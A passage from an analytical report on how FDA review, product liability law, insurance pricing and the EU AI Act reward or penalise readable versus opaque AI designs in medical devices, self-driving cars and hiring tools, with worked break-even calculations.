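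The FDA can also review a change to one part quickly. It cleared a submission for Tandem's Mobi pump ten days after receiving it (FDA, 2023), although it took almost six months to review the Omnipod 5 algorithm.

### How image software passes

According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology. IntuitionLabs is a vendor, but its total is consistent with the "more than 1,500" that a government spokesperson gave MedTech Dive that month. The FDA's list records authorisations rather than use in hospitals, and the agency describes it as incomplete.

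*Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), from the software company GigHz, reports a peer-reviewed study, led by the company's founder, of 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025. The average number per year rose from 1.8 in 1995–2014 to 264 in 2023–2025. Of the 740 companies with authorised devices, 502 had only one, so small firms can evidently afford the review.

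Most AI devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In this process, the maker compares its product with an older one on intended use, technology and test performance. The maker of a network that detects lung nodules can test it on scans kept out of training, and measure how many nodules it finds and how many healthy scans it wrongly flags. Reviewers can judge those results without understanding the network's weights.

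Regulators need to know where the company will sell the software. Suppose a network detects 92% of patients with nodules and wrongly flags 8% of the others. If half the patients have nodules, 92% of its flags are correct. If only 5% have them, about 38% are. A narrow intended use keeps the test conditions close to those in which doctors will rely on the software.

*Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) describes a recently cleared product that helps doctors find lung nodules 4 to 30 millimetres across. Broader products are beginning to appear outside the United States. In the European Union, a2z Radiology AI has certification for software that detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. Its only US clearance is for a narrower product that prioritises abdominal and pelvic scans. The company doesn't say whether it has applied for US clearance of the broader one.

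US law does reward readability in one case. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some decision-support software from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind its advice might avoid the review that an opaque competitor has to go through. The readable program then has neither a refusal risk nor an FDA compliance cost in the break-even formula. But the exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so it could not have helped a readable radiology product.

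### Is similarity a good enough test?

In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the 510(k) route. It argued that similarity to an older device does not show that a new one is safe and effective, because the older device may never have had a full review.

Standards can also slip over several generations of products. If each product may find 2 percentage points fewer nodules than the one before, a company could start with a product that finds 92% and, five generations later, sell one that finds 82%. Innolitics describes a later insulin controller whose maker used Control-IQ as the comparison device and ran a study mainly to show that the new controller was not worse by more than a set margin (non-inferiority). Outsiders can't easily check how often standards slip because, as Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the FDA's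 published summaries omit most of what applicants submit.

The FDA answers that it reviews each device's overall safety and effectiveness and checks whether the study included a suitable range of patients (AuntMinnie, *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*). It can also set requirements that apply regardless of the comparison device, so a new glucose monitor has to meet fixed accuracy limits even if its maker compares it with a mediocre predecessor. This answer is much less convincing for device categories without fixed limits.

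Stricter review would not necessarily help readable designs, because the obvious way to fix weak evidence is to run a better clinical study, and an opaque network can pass one.

### Software standards and planned changes

IEC 62304, an international standard that the FDA recognises, sets out how companies should develop, test and maintain medical software. The maker puts the software in class A if a failure can't injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Class C requires the most work, including a detailed design for each unit of code. Unlike DO-178C, the standard does not specify how much of the code the tests must cover.

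IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, gives companies a reason to keep some parts of their software separate. In an insulin app, the dosing code belongs in class C, the strictest safety class, while a chart of last month's readings might belong in class A, the least strict. If a crash in the chart could stop the dosing code, the company must treat both as class C. If it can show that the two are properly isolated, it can do less work on the chart. Dividing a neural network into smaller networks doesn't reduce the work in this way when an error in any of them could cause the same injury. The standard also doesn't require engineers to be able to read the network's objective.

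The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for significant later changes. This makes opaque software harder to update, because retraining a network may change its output on every scan.

A law passed in 2022 lets companies include a predetermined change control plan in their application. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plan describes what the company will change and how it will assess the result, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission. The maker of a nodule detector might plan to retrain it every year on scans from new machines and release the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of nodules on a fixed set of scans. Adding rib fracture detection would fall outside that plan.

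A change confined to one module is easier to describe and test, which slightly favours designs with separable parts. But these plans probably help opaque designs more, because they make it easier to get permission for each retraining.

### Generative and adaptive systems

By September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. It has designated several as "breakthrough devices", which gives their makers closer contact with reviewers but no permission to sell. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* names two, from Cognita and Aidoc, that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same status for another report-drafting product.

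In August the agency published a discussion paper on such devices. It starts from the problem that a system with open-ended inputs and variable outputs has far too many cases to test. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains the main proposal, which is modeled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety and communication. The maker would then confirm its performance under realistic conditions, for instance by running it alongside doctors without letting it affect care. The evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

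Many of these products use a general model from another company, whose training data the device maker may never see. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could give confidential technical information directly to the agency. Filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

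The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before devices go on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would suit devices that change through new models or prompts, but it depends on somebody monitoring them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well.

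FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, so none of this is policy yet. If the agency adopts the approach, a generative device with a readable objective would have to pass much the same examination as one without. A pilot programme already lets some companies, including one that offers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent, collect real-world data without prior authorisation.

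### Why insulin systems needed separate parts

An insulin system combines physical products that different companies are good at making. Patients replace a glucose sensor every week or two but may keep a pump for years, so they benefit if a new sensor works with the old pump. No doctor checks each dose, so knowing which part failed is especially important. Separating the parts also loses little information. The controller receives a glucose reading every few minutes instead of the sensor's raw electrical signal, but those readings contain most of what it needs.

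Image software had less to gain from new rules on interoperability. Pouyan Golshani, who led the study of 1,430 authorisations, points out that radiology already had digital images, common file standards and systems for sending scans to the person reading them. A company could connect its software to those systems without designing a new interface. Dividing the software's neural network into readable steps might have discarded image details, and the company could get clearance without dividing it.

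For both insulin systems and diagnostic software, the FDA mainly judges what a part does rather than how it computes its output. A company can now sell a dosing controller without building a pump, whether the controller is readable or opaque. The rules therefore make it cheaper to enter the market but don't make the FDA more likely to reject an opaque design, so they add little to the performance penalty that a readable controller can bear.

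## Liability law and insurance pricing

The FDA reviews a device before anyone can buy it, while courts and insurers deal with the harm a product does in use. They could make an opaque design more expensive than a readable one while leaving both on the market. Whether they do depends on what victims have to prove and what insurers consider when setting premiums.

### How a readable objective could help in court

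In many US states, someone injured by a badly designed product has to show, to win a claim, that its maker could have used a safer alternative at reasonable cost. The court weighs the harm the alternative would have prevented against its drawbacks, including any lost performance. In the invented robotaxi example, the inspectable design prevents 4 cents of harm per ride and the margin is $1 per ride, so it is a reasonable alternative only if its performance penalty is below 4%. The break-even penalty rose to 10% when courts treated the end-to-end design as negligent, but a court that gave full weight to the lost performance would stop treating the end-to-end design as negligent once the penalty passed 4%.

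The victim also has to show that the alternative would have prevented the crash. In most of Look's simulation runs where UniAD's planner hit a car, the hand-written replacement hit one too, so a victim of such a crash would have lost this argument.

A readable objective makes it easier to prove what went wrong, which can actually hurt the firm that uses it. Suppose the end-to-end design still causes 10 cents of harm a ride and the inspectable one 6 cents, but victims win only some of their cases:

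| Rule of proof | Victims win against the end-to-end firm | Victims win against the inspectable firm | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove the fault themselves | 30% | 60% | −0.6% |
| Courts presume a fault if the system is too complex to explain | 70% | 60% | 3.4% |

Under the first rule, the firm with the safer design pays more in damages than its rival, because only its victims can find the fault that harmed them. The second rule removes the rival's advantage.

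Readability might also reduce legal costs. Engineers can rerun a planner with a written objective on the logged scene and print the score of every path it considered, while explaining a network's choice may take months of expert work. The saving is hard to estimate, and a case that settles early may end before anyone examines the software.

### A cost function as evidence against its maker

A written objective also records how its maker weighed safety against other goals. Suppose a planner's cost function assigns 1 point to each second of delay and 100,000 points to hitting a pedestrian. The car will accept up to a 1-in-100,000 risk of hitting someone to save one second. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the function values avoiding a pedestrian collision at about $556. The engineers may have chosen the number because the planner overestimates collision risks and the car would otherwise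 never leave a junction. In a lawsuit, they would have to explain that to a jury that had seen photographs of the crash.

In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages after a 1972 Ford Pinto caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million. A California appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981 and criticised Ford's managers for weighing lives against profits when they put off cheap improvements. A separate Ford analysis, which valued a death at $200,000, became more famous than the trial evidence, although the jury never saw it, according to the legal scholar Gary Schwartz.

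In a study of almost 500 mock jurors, published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that jurors punished a company more heavily if it had compared costs and benefits before deciding against a safety improvement. They awarded even more if the company had put a higher value on a life, although a higher value should make a company more careful.

Engineers can avoid assigning a value to a collision by having the planner reject any path on which it predicts one, as PDM-Closed does with the fifteen paths it considers. But this rules out only the collisions the planner predicts, and its weights on progress and time to collision still affect how closely the car passes other people.

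End-to-end developers also leave written evidence. A plaintiff could ask to see the cost terms that GM uses in training. GM could at least answer that the trained network doesn't use them on the road, but the maker of an inspectable planner couldn't say the same.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if nobody was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. If an update or continued learning substantially changes an older product after that date, the new rules apply to the changed version, so retraining an older network could bring it under them.

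Software now counts as a product under the directive, whether a company sells it on a device or supplies it through the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, except where the property or data is used purely for work. Someone whom a lender wrongly refuses a loan because of an opaque scoring model has no claim, because the directive doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination.

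Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a European victim can't win just by pointing to a safer, readable planner. The comparison might still help to show what safety people are entitled to expect. However, according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

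The rules on evidence matter more for the choice of architecture. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the evidence in an easily understandable form, and the manufacturer may have to compile new documents. If the manufacturer fails to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

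A court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The preamble's examples of such complexity include machine learning and cases where a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant doesn't have to explain what makes the system hard to understand. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

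This is close to the second row of the table, and it gives a firm some reason to prefer a readable objective. If a firm can show from its logs that its planner scored every path correctly and chose the safest one, it has good evidence against the claim that the planner was at fault. The advantage is smaller if the crash began with a perception error. A car with a hand-written cost function may still use a neural network to detect pedestrians, and a victim whom the network failed to detect would find that failure as hard to explain as the victim of a fully end-to-end car would.

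Manufacturers can't use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, and national law can't cap it. They can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Makers of opaque systems may find this defence attractive, but member states can withdraw it for particular kinds of product.

EU member states still have to write the rules into national law. In June 2026, only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany published its act in October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that aren't parties to the case, though those suppliers may withhold their trade secrets. In Britain, the Law Commission opened a consultation that month on treating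 software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove claims outside contract law. In February 2025 it announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It did so in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Someone harmed by an AI system in a way the product rules don't cover, such as a biased refusal of credit, must therefore rely on national law and any sector-specific rules. An opaque system remains harder to challenge under those laws unless they help victims with proof.

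### The Benavides verdict

The largest verdict so far over a driver-assistance system came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A jury found against Tesla in August 2025, and the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

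The jury put 33% of the responsibility for the fatal Autopilot crash on Tesla, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). Tesla owes $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Leaving aside legal fees and the effect on other lawsuits, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla thought it had less than a 25% chance of losing this much. Tesla had some reason for confidence, since courts had dismissed many similar cases and it had settled others before trial, according to Fortune (2025).

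Tesla has appealed the verdict, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn it, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The victims' side answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open in November 2026, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

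Neither side's argument depends on whether anyone could read Autopilot's objective, but the appeal could still affect inspectable designs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief asking the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court agreed, future victims would find it harder to argue that a carmaker should have used a readable planner that most of its rivals don't use.

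### What business insurers exclude and cover

Liability influences a firm's choice of design through insurance premiums if insurers charge less for safer designs. For many business uses of AI, insurers are instead preparing to exclude the risk from coverage.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harms, which include defamation, from general business policies. Another removes cover only for the advertising harms. The third removes cover for injury and property damage from product liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers a machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or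 responses".

This definition requires that a system be trained, regardless of whether it is readable. A planner like PDM-Closed, which learned nothing from data, would fall outside it. A hybrid in which a language model proposes actions and a readable objective picks one would probably fall inside it, because the exclusion has no exception for such a safeguard. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI, in its policies covering company directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties.

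More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. An approved exclusion isn't necessarily in use, though. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusion wording, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted it (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). A lawyer quoted in the same article thought some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it.

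A small specialist market does cover AI. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them. Armilla sells cover for generative AI through Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines its cover with audits against its own standard. Testudo covers businesses that use other companies' generative AI, but does not insure the developers. It promises no invasive audits.

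These insurers ask about tests, controls and how the customer uses AI. None of the terms described here offers a lower price for a readable objective. An insurer can set a premium by testing a tool's results without knowing how the tool reaches them, and the FDA reviews imaging networks in the same way. A readable objective might help a firm pass the tests or answer the insurer's questions, but an opaque competitor with equally good results would pay the same premium.

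Insurers may eventually give more weight to design. CSIS argues that their most basic problem is not knowing which models a customer runs, what the customer uses them for, or whether the promised controls exist. It proposes independent auditors and a national database of AI incidents. Auditors could also examine a readable objective, but insurers first need to know how often AI systems cause losses and how large those losses are.

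The available cover is also small. Specialist limits reach $25–50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. A single verdict the size of Benavides would use up four-fifths of OpenAI's cover. Premiums give a developer little incentive to prevent losses far above its limit, because no insurer is charging for that risk.

### Claims and discounts for self-driving cars

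Car insurers have far more data, and some already charge different prices for human and automated driving. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes a study of liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles, on which Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Swiss Re used its own records of 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles to estimate how many claims human drivers would have caused over 25.3 million miles.

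| Claim type | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |

The intervals are rough and based only on the number of Waymo claims. Against newer human-driven cars with features such as automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims are a useful measure because they reflect fault as well as crashes, though both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results. The study shows what an insurer could save by covering Waymo's whole system instead of human drivers. As with the crash records, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from Waymo's validation layer and how much from its sensors and maps.

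The biggest advertised discount goes to Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised driving system, for which Tesla describes no written rules. In January 2026, the insurer Lemonade began charging Tesla owners in Arizona half the usual rate for each mile driven with FSD. It added Oregon in February and, according to *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026), Colorado in June.

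Lemonade bases its 50% discount for driving with FSD on Tesla's own figures, which show 52% fewer crashes with FSD overall, 63% fewer off the highway but only 14% fewer on it. An owner who uses FSD only on highways would therefore pay half price for 86% of the usual crash risk. Tesla's figures are also for a human and a computer driving together, so the discount doesn't show what an insurer would charge if the network drove alone. Electrek reports that Tesla's own insurance gives at most 10% off, and only on some parts of the cover.

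Lemonade's pricing model takes into account the version of the driving software and the precision of the car's sensors, according to a Lemonade press release. If Tesla released a version that crashed less, the price of insurance could fall just as far whether the planner was readable or opaque.

### The largest penalty that insurance savings could fund

These claim rates make it possible to estimate what insurance could contribute to the break-even penalty. With no risk of refusal and equal compliance costs, the formula leaves only the difference in insured harm between the two designs. Dividing that by revenue gives the shortfall in performance directly, if customers pay 1% less for a ride that is 1% worse:

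$$d_{\text{perf}} = \frac{c_E - c_I}{r}$$

Here $c_E$ and $c_I$ are the costs of claims per mile for the end-to-end and inspectable designs, and $r$ is revenue per mile.

Swiss Re's figures work out to 3.1 property claims and 1.0 injury claims per million miles for human drivers. Assuming $6,000 for a property claim and $30,000 for an injury claim, roughly the US averages for ordinary cars, liability claims cost 4.9 cents a mile for human drivers and 0.45 cents for Waymo. The human figure is plausible given Lemonade's advertised charge of "a few cents per mile", although Lemonade also charges a base rate and covers damage to the customer's own car.

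New York taxi fares give a rough estimate of a robotaxi's revenue per mile. The metered rate rose to 70 cents per fifth of a mile, or $3.50 a mile, in December 2022. If a robotaxi charged that rate and drove 40% of its miles without a passenger, it would earn $2.10 per mile driven, rounded here to $2.

| End-to-end design's claims | Inspectable design's claims | Saving per mile | Penalty it could fund |
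|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | None | 4.9 cents | 2.5% |
| Same as human drivers | Same as Waymo | 4.5 cents | 2.2% |
| Twice Waymo's | Same as Waymo | 0.45 cents | 0.2% |
| Same as Waymo | None | 0.45 cents | 0.2% |

On these assumptions, insurance savings alone could offset a performance penalty of at most about 2.5%, and only if the end-to-end car caused as many claims as human drivers and the inspectable car caused none. If the end-to-end car is already as safe as Waymo, the limit is about 0.2%. On the fairer driving benchmarks, the penalty for a hand-written planner is roughly 2% to 11%, so insurance savings could offset it only at the very bottom of that range.

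The limits are sensitive to the size of claims, and lawyers may ask for more from a large technology company than from an ordinary driver. If the average injury claim cost $100,000, the limits would rise to about 6% and 0.5%. They would rise further if the premium included the insurer's expenses and profit. Cheaper rides would also raise them, because the same saving would be a larger share of revenue.

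Rare, very large verdicts could matter more than ordinary claims. A $243 million judgment every billion miles would cost 24 cents a mile, or 12% of revenue, while one every 10 billion miles would cost 1.2%. Tesla's driver-assistance systems have covered billions of miles, and Benavides was the first major victory for plaintiffs in a fatal Autopilot case, so the lower figure is probably closer for now. A firm that thought a readable objective would prevent such a verdict could justify a larger performance penalty than its premiums alone would justify. But premiums may not reflect that saving, because some US states bar insurers from paying punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of the Benavides award.

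## What the EU AI Act's high-risk rules require of a design

Insurance savings can offset only a small performance penalty, but in the robotaxi example a 10% chance of refusal by an authority raised the break-even penalty to 12.5%. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law that could create such a chance. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring and credit scoring and many medical devices. Most of the requirements apply to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and some apply to the deployer, which uses it. An opaque end-to-end system can probably meet all of them, so the Act helps readable designs mainly because they cost less to bring into compliance.

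### Which systems, and from when

In the original text, archived as AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The definition therefore covers both a planner with a written cost function and a network that learned by imitation. But the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. For example, a program that only gives job applicants ten points for a driving licence is outside the Act. This exclusion is the largest advantage the Act gives to any readable design, but a company loses it as soon as it uses a learned component to process the applications.

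The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and product laws in Annex I. Section A covers medical devices, so the high-risk duties apply to an automated insulin controller. Section B covers cars and aircraft, and AI systems in those products are exempt from nearly all of the duties. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those products.

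The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending regulation known as the Omnibus postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. A system already on the market when the duties take effect generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch an opaque tool before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes to its design.

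### Risk management and the technical file

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". Read alone, this clause could be a strong reason to use a readable objective. If engineers know how to build one that would prevent some harm, it is technically feasible, and the clause has no exception for lost performance.

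The rest of Article 9 weakens this argument a good deal. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, and it requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". In practice the provider makes that judgment first. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and an opaque network can pass such tests. For instance, the provider of a hiring network might require it to shortlist equally qualified men and women at nearly the same rate, and then test whether it does.

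Article 11 requires the provider to write a technical file before the system goes on sale. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much its various parameters matter. The engineers behind PDM-Closed, the driving planner that scores fifteen paths, could copy their scoring function into the file, while the developer of an end-to-end network has only a training objective to report.

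Stating the training objective probably satisfies Annex IV. The requirement covers what the system is designed to optimise, and people choose a training objective when they design a network. Annex IV also applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so it would be odd to read it as a ban on networks that optimise nothing once they run.

A formula alone would probably not be enough, though. Suppose a hiring model learned to predict which applicants recruiters invited to interview. Its provider could truthfully write that the model minimises cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, but an inspector would learn almost nothing from that. Article 11 requires information clear enough for an authority to assess compliance, and Article 10 requires the provider to consider what its data are supposed to measure. In an adequate file, the provider would explain that the model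 imitates recruiters' past invitations, which may not have gone to the people who would have done the job best.

An inspector can also compare a readable design's documented objective with the one running in the product, but has to rely on tests for a network. Annex IV does not require more than tests.

The wording on parameters is harder to apply. Nobody can state the relevance of each of the billions of weights in a language model, so a provider would presumably describe the main inputs and settings instead. Courts haven't ruled on this because the duty doesn't apply yet.

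The file must also record trade-offs the provider made when choosing technical solutions to comply with the Act. A company that rejected a more transparent design because it was 3% less accurate might have to document that decision and keep the record for ten years. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court could order the company to disclose it.

### Transparency, oversight and accuracy

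Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This duty concerns the output, so the deployer need not understand the computation behind it. For example, an opaque hiring tool might score an applicant at 80, with instructions stating that nine in ten past applicants with that score passed their probation. A recruiter can interpret and use this score without knowing how the network produced it. The type and degree of transparency need only be "appropriate", and only "where applicable" must the instructions cover the system's ability to explain its output.

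Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its capacities and limits, interpreting and overriding its output, and stopping it. A stop button works on any architecture. For interpretation, the provider may take into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", which seems to allow tools that explain an opaque model's output after the fact.

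A supporter of readable designs could reply that such oversight isn't effective. A recruiter who sees only a score of 58 can overrule it, but has little idea when to do so. If the screen also shows zero points for qualifications, and the applicant's certificate is in the file, the recruiter can see the mistake. This is a good argument for some kinds of error, but in experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people shown a transparent model of apartment prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. Readability may help trained inspectors more than busy recruiters.

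Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but sets no minimum. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a hybrid design with a simple fallback would fit this requirement well. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, which could hurt readable products because buyers will see a figure for accuracy but not for readability. In the logit model of customer choice, a product that is 5% less accurate than its only rival keeps 44% of customers if their sensitivity to performance is 5, but only 27% if publishing the figures raises their sensitivity to 20.

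### Who decides whether a system complies

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, in its original wording, which the Omnibus has since amended in parts, describes this procedure as one that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", meaning an independent assessor approved by a government. Only providers of biometric systems may have to use one, if they haven't fully applied the relevant standards. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of self-assessment, in which the provider checks its quality management, technical file and development process against the Act.

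A national authority can still order a system off the market later, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If authorities inspected one in 50 hiring tools each year and withdrew one in ten of the opaque tools they inspected, an opaque tool would face a refusal risk of 0.2% a year. With the margins from the robotaxi example, that risk would add only 0.17 percentage points to the break-even penalty.

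An insulin controller is in a different position because EU medical device law already requires a notified body to assess it, and that assessment will include the AI Act's requirements. Refusal is therefore a real risk. But the assessor will apply the same wording on appropriate transparency and acceptable risk, so an opaque controller with good clinical results need not face a much greater risk of refusal than an inspectable one.

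Article 43 allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies for more of the uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors. If assessors found opaque systems harder to approve, this change would matter more to readable designs than anything now in Articles 9 to 15.

Retraining could also be expensive, because a provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The exception is for changes to a continually learning system that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. Like the FDA's change control plans, this exception probably helps opaque systems more than inspectable ones.

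### What people can demand to know

Article 86 applies to most kinds of Annex III system. When a decision based on one significantly affects someone, that person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The deployer must provide them, so an employer might need information that only its software vendor has. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

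The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made entirely by computer. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Companies therefore can't avoid the GDPR just by having one firm calculate the score and another send the refusal.

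In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, the Court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

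The ruling helps readable designs less than one might expect. A cost function printed in full could be the sort of formula the Court considered inadequate, but a company with an opaque model can change one fact, run the model again and report the new result. This comparison is exact, whereas a simplified model fitted to the opaque model's behaviour might not describe the procedure "actually applied".

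With hundreds of inputs, however, many different changes could turn a refusal into an acceptance, and the company chooses which to report. It could mention a late payment and leave out the applicant's postcode. Such a factor would be harder to hide in the credit scorecard described earlier. The applicant scored 85 against a cut-off of 100, and anyone can work out that a perfect payment record would have brought her to 110.

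In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc questions how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but concludes that it can still be useful, partly because it also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If courts adopt that test, a company may have to show that it reported the factors that mattered most, which would be easier with a readable scorer.

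### What the draft standards settle

Technical standards could make words like "appropriate" more precise. *Standard Setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that authorities and courts presume a company complies with a legal requirement if it follows a standard that the Commission has formally cited for that requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards for the Act.

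Most of the standards for these rules are unfinished. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, showed the standard on quality management as published and those on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight as drafts. In June, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed even the quality management standard as not harmonised with the Act, so following it did not yet give companies the legal presumption of conformity.

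CEN and CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One company could let a network wrongly reject up to 2% of qualified applicants and another up to 10%, and both could follow the standard if they justified their criteria.

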